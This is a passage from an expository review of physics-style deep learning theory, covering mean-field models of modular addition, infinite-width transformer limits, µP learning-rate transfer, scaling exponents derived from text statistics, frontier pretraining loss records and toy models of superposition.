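Now consider a neuron whose weights for n form a wave of amplitude A, and whose weights for m form a wave of the same frequency and amplitude B. For each frequency, its probability satisfies

−log p = P · [(A² + B²)/2 − u r² A²B² + (γ/6)(A⁶ + B⁶)] + constant

where u = 2σ_a²P²/(Nσ⁴). The reward A²B² requires waves for both numbers. The neuron squares their sum, which produces the product of the two waves, and

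2 cos(θn) cos(θm) = cos(θ(n + m)) + cos(θ(n − m)), with θ = 2πk/P

So the neuron's activation contains a wave in n + m, which is needed to compute the output. Rubin and colleagues chose the final term, an extra penalty with strength γ, because it simplifies the mathematics. They got similar qualitative results with a more natural penalty.

**Why the change is abrupt.** For small waves, the penalty A² + B² outweighs the reward, which depends on the fourth power of the amplitude. A slightly wavy neuron gains nothing, while a strongly wavy one can gain a lot. The most probable amplitude is therefore either zero or some large value. Physicists call a jump between two such states a first-order phase transition, and the condensation of steam is the standard example. Rubin and colleagues solved the equations numerically for P = 401 and N = 1,000, and lowered the noise, which has much the same effect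 as adding data:

| Noise σ² | Typical amplitude of a given frequency |
|---|---|
| Above 0.227 | Close to zero |
| 0.227 to 0.175 | Close to zero in some neurons, large in others |
| Below 0.175 | Large |

In the middle range, neurons with large waves coexist with neurons without them, like water droplets in steam. Both kinds remain because the error shrinks as more neurons develop waves, which reduces the benefit of developing one. The error drops by about 30 percent over this range.

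Before the transition, the kernel gives equal weight to all 160,000 combinations of nonzero frequencies k and k′. To do well, it needs a number of examples proportional to P², which amounts to the entire addition table, so the network can only memorize. After the transition, the kernel gives more weight to the waves in n + m. Rubin and colleagues connect this change to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts getting new ones right only much later.

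### What experiments confirm about modular addition

Vaintrob and Greenspan describe this account as verified to extremely high precision and say that it predicts the fraction of the data at which the network starts to generalize. The evidence for modular addition is weaker than that. Rubin and colleagues call their solution "consistent with" earlier experiments by Gromov, in which networks learned cosine-shaped weights. Their calculation assumes that the network trains on every possible sum, so there are no unseen sums to generalize to.

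The precise measurements come from another task, in which the correct answer depends on a single direction in a 150-dimensional input, through a linear term and a cubic term. Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks at several sizes. At the reference size, each network had 700 neurons and was trained on 3,000 examples. The theory predicted that a second group of neurons, aligned with the direction, would appear as the noise fell to about 0.18. The measured distribution moved closer to the predicted one as the networks got larger. In the kernel limit, learning the cubic term would take about 500,000 examples.

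By then, Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered a small one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarizes their work. They found that the model converted both inputs into waves of various frequencies and combined them using trigonometric identities. They also found that during training the model first memorized the examples, then built the general solution, and finally removed what it had memorized. The components of the general solution appeared before the model suddenly improved on new sums.

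The theory and the reverse engineering agree that the network represents numbers as waves. This is strong evidence that the waves come from the task, because the two networks had different designs and training methods. (It is less clear that they combine the waves in the same way. Vaintrob and Greenspan mention a technical difference, whereas Vaintrob's later post describes the mechanism as the same.)

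Vaintrob and Greenspan argue that the theory would have produced Nanda's interpretation "for free" if nobody had found it. Rubin and colleagues did derive the waves without looking inside a trained network. But they worked with reverse-engineered solutions that were already published, and they chose a network and a penalty that made the equations solvable. The theory also treats all frequencies alike, so it cannot predict which ones a particular network will use, whereas Nanda and colleagues could identify them by inspecting their model.

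### Attention heads in infinite transformers

*Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) works out what happens during a transformer's training when the size of each attention head, the number of heads or the number of layers goes to infinity. Each head determines how much information tokens take from one another by comparing a key from one token with a query from another. The key and query are both lists of N numbers, where N is the size of the head.

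If N grows, the comparison must be divided by N to keep training stable, instead of by √N as in the original transformer. All the heads in a layer then learn the same thing, so the layer behaves as if it had one head. If the number of heads grows while N stays fixed, the heads remain different. Each head responds separately to averages over all the heads, much as a single neuron responds to its background, and the theory describes the distribution of the heads.

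As a network gets more layers, each layer's contribution has to shrink. If it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of layers, the weights inside each layer stop learning, although the activations still change. If it shrinks in proportion to one over the number of layers, the attention weights can learn, but the initial network has less structure.

The choice of limit therefore matters, because a limit with identical heads could not describe a model that needs several kinds of attention. Bordelon and colleagues confirmed the effect in small image transformers with 16 heads. After 2,500 training steps, the variation between heads shrank in proportion to 1/N² as N grew when they divided by N, but did not shrink when they divided by √N.

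They also trained small language models on web text. They started with four layers, eight heads and eight numbers per head, then enlarged one of these dimensions at a time, up to 64 layers, 128 heads or 128 numbers per head. The models with many heads and those with large heads learned nearly the same pattern of similarities between tokens. Larger heads helped more when the comparison was divided by √N, as expected if diverse heads are useful. However, as they added heads, the loss levelled off at around 5, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 150.

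The exact equations also leave out much of how developers train large models. They cover plain gradient descent, while most developers train transformers with the Adam optimizer, and they hold the number of training steps fixed as the model grows. Solving them in realistic settings takes too much computing power, so Bordelon and colleagues trained large networks instead of calculating the limit. They say that large networks in practice do not generally operate close to that limit. The theory predicts how diverse the attention heads will be, but not what any of them will attend to.

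### Do finite networks approximate infinite ones?

Most of these solutions assume a network with two layers, Bayesian sampling, or artificial data. In *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, Golikov (2020) found that the mean-field limit approximated finite networks better than the kernel limit did, unless learning rates were very small. He concluded that both limits had considerable limitations. In his framework, ordinary gradient descent had no useful mean-field limit for networks with more than two hidden layers. According to Simon and colleagues, later scaling rules extended feature learning to infinitely wide networks of any depth.

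The Discretization Hypothesis is meant to connect these limits to real networks. If it holds, a finite network should usually perform worse than the infinite one but need less data, time, memory and computation. A general benefit unique to finite networks would count against it. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely.

Two results look like counterexamples. Vyas and colleagues found that widening an image network eventually made it worse, but their networks were approaching the kernel limit, where features stop changing. The hypothesis can only hold for a suitable limit. Rubin and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 600 examples of their cubic task. Those with 700 neurons learned the cubic term and showed grokking, while the theory expects very wide networks not to learn the term from so few examples. This seems to be a benefit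 of finite width. But in their theory, the transition depends on the combination

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs. More data or less noise can therefore compensate for a larger N, so narrowness is not the only way to get the benefit.

Making a network infinitely large while keeping its dataset fixed creates another problem. The network can fit the data perfectly, so this limit cannot reproduce the scaling laws that relate loss to model size. In practice, developers increase data and model size together. The largest Llama 2 model, for example, had about 29 training tokens per weight. Simon and colleagues suggest that theorists probably need limits in which data and model size grow at a fixed ratio.

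A recent theorem supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), which Vaintrob wrote with Kaarel Hänni, proves roughly that an infinitely wide mean-field network can learn a function of d inputs from a number of examples polynomial in d if and only if some network of width polynomial in d can compute it. In the kernel limit, some of these functions require exponentially many examples.

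One direction of the proof turns a narrow network into a wide one by copying every neuron in two neighbouring middle layers k times and dividing the weights between them by k. Each neuron receives k copies of every signal at 1/k of the strength, so the output stays the same. There are k² copies of each weight at 1/k of its size, so the sum of squared weights stays the same too. In the other direction, removing neurons at random from a wide network leaves a narrower one that behaves almost identically.

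The theorem assumes Bayesian learning, and its bounds get much worse with depth. Vaintrob thinks they may be practical for networks with two or three layers but are of only theoretical interest for deep ones. The theorem also concerns which functions a network can learn, so a narrow network and an infinite one could learn the same function but represent it differently. Vaintrob expects them to find similar mechanisms, arguing that good predictive models of the same data tend to share patterns, but the theorem does not prove that they will.

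### Whole networks and single mechanisms

Vaintrob and Greenspan ask which mechanisms inside a real network behave as they would at infinite width. They say it makes no sense to ask whether real models are in the kernel or mean-field regime, because the distinction applies to infinitely wide networks and no real model is wide enough compared with its training data. The mechanism for modular addition behaves as it would in the mean-field limit, while recognizing handwritten digits is closer to the kernel case.

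In a later post, Vaintrob explains how this could work in a large model. Learning all of language may take more data than any limit allows for, but a single component of the model may need very little, so the network could be effectively infinite for that component. The components would also share a limited total weight, so each would be under a stronger penalty on large weights than it would be alone. This would push each component towards mean-field behaviour even if the developer had not chosen mean-field scaling.

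He presents this as a conjecture and gives several reasons why it may be incomplete. Some mechanisms mix kernel and mean-field behaviour. Others may depend on one or a few neurons, as some circuits in image models seem to, and averaging over a population cannot describe them. He hopes, but has not shown, that the theory will explain induction heads, which help language models continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

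Solving a task in isolation may not be enough to explain how a language model does it. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a circle that resembles the waves in the theory of modular addition, but it does not use the circle to add months, probably because it had to learn ordinary addition anyway. The circle can also form without arithmetic, since Karkada and colleagues derive it from text statistics alone.

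## Training experiments that test predictions of hyperparameters and loss

Two predictions from physics-style theory are about training real language models. Developers can use one to choose a large model's learning rate from experiments on a small one. The other is how fast loss falls as the amount of training data increases.

### Keeping the learning rate fixed as a network widens

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, training wastes much of its computation. Trying ten learning rates on a frontier model would be too expensive, so developers tune a small model and need a rule for transferring the setting to a larger one. Yang and Hu derived one such rule, maximal update parameterization (µP), in 2021 from the limit in which infinitely wide networks still learn features.

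A hidden neuron sums N weighted inputs. As in the feature-learning limit, the contributions from its random initial weights partly cancel, but those from the changes made in training add together. Suppose the inputs and the initial sum are about 1. The Adam optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient, so one step changes the sum by about Nη. With N = 1,000 and η = 0.001, the change is about 1. With N = 10,000 and the same η, it is about 10, much larger than the initial sum.

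µP chooses the settings so that one step changes a neuron's total input by a similar amount at every width. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) takes this criterion as its starting point too. For hidden weights, it means dividing the learning rate by ten when the width grows tenfold. Other weights need different treatment:

| Weights | Typical initial size | Learning rate under Adam |
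|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first hidden layer | Independent of N | Independent of N |
| Between hidden layers | 1/√N | Proportional to 1/N |
| From the last hidden layer to the output | 1/N | Proportional to 1/N |

The blog post *Why Your Learning Rate Doesn't Transfer* describes small networks trained without such a rule for four Adam steps, all at the same learning rate. Their outputs were similar in size at the start, but after training the average output was 0.87 at width 128, 7.4 at width 2,048 and 342 at width 8,192.

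Under µP, a training run at one width looks much like a run at another, and both approach the same infinite-width limit. The base learning rate that works best in a small network should therefore also work best in a large one. µP converts this base rate into a separate rate for each group of weights. In *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, Hayou (2025) proved that the best base rate transfers across widths in deep linear networks, but the proof does not cover transformers. As the width grows, the best base rate approaches a nonzero constant under µP, while the best rate under the standard scheme drifts towards zero.

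### How well the settings transfer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, tuned hyperparameters on small transformers and copied them to much larger ones. Hyperparameters from a 13-million-weight model gave better results on the 350-million-weight BERT-large than those previously published. Hyperparameters from a 40-million-weight model did the same for the 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3, and the search for them used 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model.

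Later experiments mostly support learning rate transfer across width under µP, according to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026). But a large 2024 evaluation cast doubt on the assumption that weight changes align with activations, and produced a different rule that worked at least as well. Transfer across depth is less settled. The learning rate seems to transfer if each layer's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of layers, although the layers may learn less diverse features. Published results conflict for other ways of scaling depth.

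Even where transfer works, the theory may not explain why. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, keeps the changes in representations similar across widths. The paper argues that µP acts mainly as a warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start, and that developers could largely replace it with an adjusted warmup schedule. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) similarly concludes that the quantity to transfer is an effective learning rate, which depends on both the learning rate and the weight decay. The theory could plausibly fail later in training because infinite-width limits usually hold the number of training steps fixed as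 width grows, while real runs are very long.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared µP with a purely empirical method. They trained models with 550 million to 3 billion weights at various learning rates and fitted a formula for the best one:

best η ∝ M^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35)

where M is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the data lowers the best rate by 22 percent, and doubling the model size lowers it by 14 percent. The original µP rule has no term for the amount of data, so they gave µP the benefit of published corrections for training length, weight decay and depth.

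They then used each method to pretrain mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Such models use only some of their weights for each token (1.3 billion in the larger model). At both sizes, the model with the fitted learning rate did better on multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese. The two methods also used different initial weights, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of µP's rule for width. Still, this is a poor result for µP at a scale much closer to commercial training than most theoretical work.

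### Did anyone need the theory?

*Quick Paper Review* accepts that rules such as µP are the main practical success of this kind of theory, but objects that developers could have found them by experiment or from a toy model. The formula of Zhou and colleagues supports the point about experiment. On toy models, the reviewer recalls that Yang derived much of µP from a simple multi-layer linear network. This second point is an objection to the heavy mathematics of infinite width more than to physics-style theory, since solving toy models is one of that theory's main methods. The short calculation with 1,000 and 10,000 inputs already gives the rule for hidden weights.

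Accounts of how much engineers use µP also differ. Based on conversations with deep learning engineers, the reviewer reports that academic theories of this kind have not helped them with large language models. Zhou and colleagues call µP widely adopted. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote *Tensor Programs V*, so OpenAI has known about the method from the start. That does not establish how OpenAI trains its current models.

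Like the limit it comes from, µP concerns how much representations change, not what they encode. Representations can also change substantially without µP. In Zhou and colleagues' ordinary training runs, update sizes stayed stable for long periods and were fairly uniform across layers.

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argues that the difficulty of extending theory to frontier models is evidence that the complexity missing from the theory is in the data. A recent theory of scaling laws starts from the data.

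### Deriving a scaling exponent from text

A scaling law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the exponent is the line's steepness (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). Developers normally find the exponent by training several models and fitting a line. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived the exponent in four steps for the case in which data, rather than model size or computing power, limits performance.

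1. **Correlations fade with distance.** For each distance n, count how often every pair of tokens occurs n positions apart, and subtract the number expected by chance. The strongest pattern in this table (its largest singular value) shrinks roughly as n^(−β).
2. **Limited data hide weak correlations.** Counts from P tokens of text have random errors of about P^(−1/2). A correlation stands out only if n^(−β) is larger than this, which requires n to be less than about P^(1/2β). This distance, n*(P), is the context the model can use.
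3. **More context makes the next token easier to predict.** The conditional entropy Hₙ is the loss of an ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens. It approaches a floor H∞, with Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ).
4. **The usable context determines the loss.** Replacing n with P^(1/2β) gives

L(P) − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/2β)

The last step assumes that the model quickly learns to use the tokens within reach, so it is limited mainly by the context it cannot yet use. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, because the number of possible contexts grows so fast with length. Their theory therefore applies to networks that learn features, but it does not describe how they learn them.

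They measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two rows of the table follow from the formulas.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted scaling exponent γ/2β | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
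| Growth of usable context with ten times the data | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Fall in excess loss with ten times the data | 35% | 28% |

### Predicted and measured exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text and compared the slope of the resulting loss curves with the prediction. On WikiText, the 95 percent interval for the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range at all 8 data sizes. On TinyStories, the two overlapped for fits that used up to 10 of the first 12 data sizes. The researchers expect the law to break down at the largest sizes, where the usable context approaches the model's maximum context length.

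Overlap with the predicted range is a fairly lenient test for WikiText because the range is wide. Halving the excess loss would take about 390 times as much data at the lower end of the range and about 65 times as much at the upper end.

The theory also predicts that the amount of data a model needs to use n tokens of context should grow as n^(2β). On TinyStories, using 20 tokens of context should take about 3.4 times as much data as using 10. To test this, Cagnetta and colleagues plotted a separate loss curve for each n, using only tokens with exactly n tokens before them. If the data is rescaled by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ), the curves for all values of n should fall on top of each other. The curves matched closely in the GPT-2-style models, and the match got visibly worse when β was moved outside its measured range. This is stronger evidence than the slope alone, because the same two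 numbers have to fit many curves at once. The LLaMA-style model on TinyStories was an exception. Its curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88, and this difference remains unexplained.

They also tested the assumption that a model learns quickly from context within its reach. With more data, the remaining error for contexts of up to 12 tokens in a GPT-2-style model fell faster than the overall loss, as the theory requires.

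**The entropy exponent γ comes from trained models.** Cagnetta and colleagues could measure β by counting pairs of tokens, but nobody can measure Hₙ that way, since most long contexts never occur twice. Instead, they trained a model on as much of the text as possible and measured how its loss fell as it saw more context. The theory therefore uses how a trained model's loss depends on context to predict how loss depends on the amount of training data. This is a real prediction because the estimate of γ doesn't use the dependence on data. But making the prediction for a new body of text requires first training a good model on it.

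There is some evidence that γ is a property of the text rather than of transformers. Cagnetta and colleagues got similar curves from Mamba, which has a different architecture, and from a method that looks up matching passages in the text without a neural network. Earlier researchers estimated γ at 0.23 by compressing text, mostly news articles. Using that value for WikiText would lower the predicted exponent from 0.14 to 0.12, which is still within its margin of error.

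**The tests are small.** The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time. On WikiText, correlations also fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the prediction uses only the rate at shorter distances. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether usable context still limits the loss at current industrial scale.

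### Power laws without power laws in the data

Cagnetta and colleagues trace the scaling law to power laws in language. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found a scaling law even when the training data had no such power laws. They built a random graph of about 8,000 points and 53,000 links, generated sequences by repeatedly stepping from a point to a random neighbour, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. The number of links per point clusters around an average, and correlations along a sequence fade exponentially, so neither follows a power law.

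The loss still followed a power law. Its excess over the best possible value fell roughly as M^(−1.03) with model size M, and as D^(−0.75) with the amount of data D. The power law's squared error was smaller than the best exponential curve's, by a factor of about 24 for data and about 7 for model size.

Some power-law improvement with the amount of data, D, was to be expected here. Even a program that only counted the steps from each point would have an excess loss falling as 1/D, because random errors in the counts shrink as 1/√D and the excess loss depends on their square. The transformers improved more slowly than this, and counting does not explain why their loss depends on model size. In other theories, the cause lies inside the network. For example, Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes part of the loss to superposition, the encoding of more features than there are dimensions.

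The two sets of results can both be right. In a random walk, the next point depends only on the current one, so a longer context doesn't help. All the improvement comes from making better use of that one token, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that errors of this kind are minor in natural language. Barkeshli and colleagues show that a power law in the loss does not by itself imply power laws in the data, but they do not show that the exponent for natural language comes from something other than context.

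The exponents for text are harder to reconcile. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the loss on web text fell roughly as D^(−0.5), much faster than the exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted. The texts and training set-ups differ, but the treatment of the loss floor may matter too. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate the floor and subtract it before fitting the exponent, and they warn that skipping this step can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Cagnetta and colleagues include the floor in their formula, but they rescale the curves by multiplying the whole loss by a power of n, which effectively sets the floor to zero.

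Suppose the loss has a floor of 1.5 and the excess above it falls from 2 to 0.2 as the data grow a hundredfold, giving an exponent of 0.5. The total loss then falls from 3.5 to 1.7, and a power law fitted to those two values without subtracting the floor has an exponent of only 0.16. If the same mistake affected both γ and the measured slope, the prediction could match the measurement even though both were too low. Nobody knows the true floor for English text, so this possibility doesn't refute the result.

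Barkeshli and colleagues also varied the complexity of the text. They trained models on web text, on text generated by small language models, and on text in which each token depended only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. In other experiments, two-layer transformers with a context of 100 tokens reproduced the main published scaling results for language. They also reproduced a well-known disagreement over how developers should divide computing power between model size and data, which turned out to depend largely on whether one counts the weights that represent individual tokens. A two-layer model and a frontier model surely differ in what they encode, so we can learn little about those differences from the existence of a power law.

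### Pretraining loss at the frontier

Until recently, outsiders could not check how pretraining loss had changed in the leading closed models. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use its measure, log-perplexity, in shared safety standards. Log-perplexity is another name for the average loss per token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase.

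According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across these scores, the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from 37 to 40 to 47 percent.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier pace and about one year at the later pace.

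Extrapolating the earlier trend would have given a badly wrong prediction, but this does not refute scaling laws. The record plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training computation. A scaling law holds for a fixed recipe, meaning a particular architecture, optimizer and mix of data. If the recipe stays the same and computation grows by a constant factor each year, the excess loss falls by a constant percentage each year, so the yearly improvement shrinks. The acceleration must come from something else, such as a much larger increase in computation, a better recipe or a change in what the test measures.

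A better training recipe can lower the whole loss curve without changing its exponent. With the WikiText exponent, a recipe that learned as much from one token as the old one did from ten would cut the excess loss by 28 percent at every scale, so the old law would overestimate it. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures share the same exponent for a given text and differ only in such shifts. If so, their theory would predict the slope of the new curve but not its height, which a developer would have to measure again after each change of recipe. A different mix of training data could also change the slope.

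gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for OpenAI's acceleration. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of computing power at nearly the same time. This fits the reading of the chart in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which notes little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

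The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The held-out dataset is small. Recent models may also have trained on more code, which would make them look better on a test of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined this last concern in 19 models with public weights. His main results were about the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or other material.

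In December, Kaplan (2026) published a similar record for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic's loss also fell over time. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which he considers a reason not to base a limit on AI development on it.

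### From loss to representations

Later training can greatly change a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates that among open models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as for the best open models overall. If pretraining loss cannot distinguish models with such different abilities, we cannot use it to tell whether reinforcement learning has given one of them an unintended goal.

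Even for base models, loss is a very coarse measure. Suppose a model learns a fact that matters for one token in a million, and this raises the probability of the correct token from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. The average loss falls by less than 0.000005, far too little to show up in a loss reported to two decimal places, but the fact could still be important for safety. Conversely, Ivanov notes that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss but could be as capable as any other.

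Nobody had a theory linking specific loss values to specific abilities either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. Predicting what a model represents at a given loss would presumably be even harder.

Cagnetta and colleagues' usable context is the most promising exception, because it limits what information a model can use. If a model trained on P tokens cannot learn dependencies longer than n*(P), then encoding information about tokens further back than that would not help it predict the next one. On WikiText, a model should need about 3.7 times as much data to use a context twice as long. As the training dataset grows, a character's name from 20 tokens back should therefore begin to influence predictions before a name from 40 tokens back does.

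Researchers could test this inside the model by training models on increasing amounts of text, using probes to look for information about a token n positions back, and editing that information to see whether the model's prediction changes. Cagnetta and colleagues tested the idea only through the loss. Their curves show that longer contexts become useful at roughly the predicted amounts of data, but not whether the model encodes a name, a topic or a grammatical pattern, or what shape that encoding takes.

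Convolutional networks can beat this limit in artificial languages with a hierarchical structure, because they use the same operation at every position and can apply what they learn at one position to the others. Cagnetta and colleagues do not know whether any architecture could do the same for natural language.

It may also be too loose to matter for the largest models. If WikiText's roughly 100 million tokens give a usable context of 30 tokens, and the same law continues to hold, the two trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 2 would allow about 6,000 tokens of context. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096. The true figure could be very different, since correlations on WikiText already decay at a different rate beyond 32 tokens.

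## Toy models of superposition and their tests in language models

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard studied how features are stored in a network small enough to analyze in detail. They wanted to explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Their hypothesis, called superposition, was that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

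### A network that compresses known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made up their own. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Most features are absent from any given input and have the value zero. The others take random values between 0 and 1, and in the basic version all the features are independent. The network has to compress the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then restore it:

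h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that encodes feature i. The loss is the weighted squared error, Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with the ReLU did the same when features were usually present, but began to encode more than m features as they made the features rarer.

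### When sharing pays

Suppose three equally important features have to fit into two dimensions. To keep the sums short, let each feature be either present (1), with probability p, or absent (0). The network has three sensible options:

- **Drop one feature.** Two features get an axis each, and the network always guesses the average value, p, for the third. The expected error is p(1 − p).
- **Pair two features.** One feature gets its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. If both of these are present, they cancel out and the network misses both. The expected error is 2p².
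- **Use a triangle.** The three directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −1/2. When one feature is present, the other two read −1/2, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, zero. When two are present, each reads 1/2 instead of 1. When all three are present, they cancel out. The expected error is 1.5p²(1 + p).

| Probability that a feature is present | Drop one | Pair | Triangle |
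|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00020 | 0.00015 |

Arranging three features as a triangle in two dimensions gives a lower error than dropping one of them when each feature's probability of being active, p, is below one third. At p = 0.01, the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller, because rare features seldom occur together.

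The ReLU matters for reading features as well as for storing them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses two features that share one axis in opposite directions. A linear probe can account for only half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are, while a ReLU readout accounts for nearly all of it when they are rare. A linear probe can therefore miss a feature that the network encodes.

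### Abrupt changes and regular shapes

In the example, the best arrangement switches suddenly at p = 1/3, where the error curves cross. Elhage and colleagues found similar switches in trained networks and confirmed by calculation that some were first-order phase transitions, like the one in the theory of modular addition.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to fit 400 features into 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, it used about half a dimension per feature, because the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. At other levels of sparsity, features formed triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons. These shapes resemble solutions to a classic physics problem about how electric charges that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly a peculiarity of the toy model. They expected superposition itself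 to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the results about geometry and learning dynamics would.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested dependent features. When some features tended to occur together, the network made their directions perpendicular if it had enough room. With less room, it placed them side by side, and with even less, it merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

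### Computing with shared neurons

A real network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each feature and found that it could do so using neurons shared among features. In general, though, a network of a given size can compute fewer features than it can store. Shi and colleagues, explaining a result by Adler and Shavit, write that the number of sparse features that m dimensions can store grows exponentially with m. But a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any chosen list of "A and B" features can compute at most roughly m²/log m of them.

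Small experiments have also been hard to interpret. One network with 50 hidden neurons seemed to apply a ReLU to 100 separate features, beating a baseline that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Later researchers showed that the task accidentally included linear mixing of the features, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. In a further experiment, the network learned to share neurons on the corrected task, but only when the loss penalized large errors more heavily than the usual squared loss does.

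### Predicting loss from overlaps

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy model to predict how loss falls as a language model gets wider. Their geometric argument uses the fact that the squared overlap between any direction in m dimensions and a random one averages 1/m. If the first axis lies along the first direction, the squared overlap is the square of the random direction's first coordinate. A random direction of length 1 has m squared coordinates that add up to 1, and all axes are equivalent, so each squared coordinate averages 1/m.

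Arranging the directions carefully hardly helps if there are many of them. The mean squared overlap between n directions of length 1 cannot be lower than

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, this limit is 0.00098, compared with 0.001 for random directions.

If feature j is present and feature i is absent, output i wrongly receives the overlap between their directions. The squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, so the loss should fall as 1/m, halving when the width m doubles.

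This prediction assumes strong superposition, in which the network encodes all the features. If a network kept only the most frequent features, its loss would be proportional to the total frequency of the features it dropped. When the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, this loss falls with width m as m^(−(α−1)). With α = 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by only 13 percent.

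Liu and colleagues switched a toy network between the two regimes by changing its weight decay. Under strong superposition, the exponent stayed near 1 for many frequency distributions and rose only when the frequencies were very uneven.

They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for the next token. The mean squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the loss with

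L = C/m^a + a part that does not depend on model size

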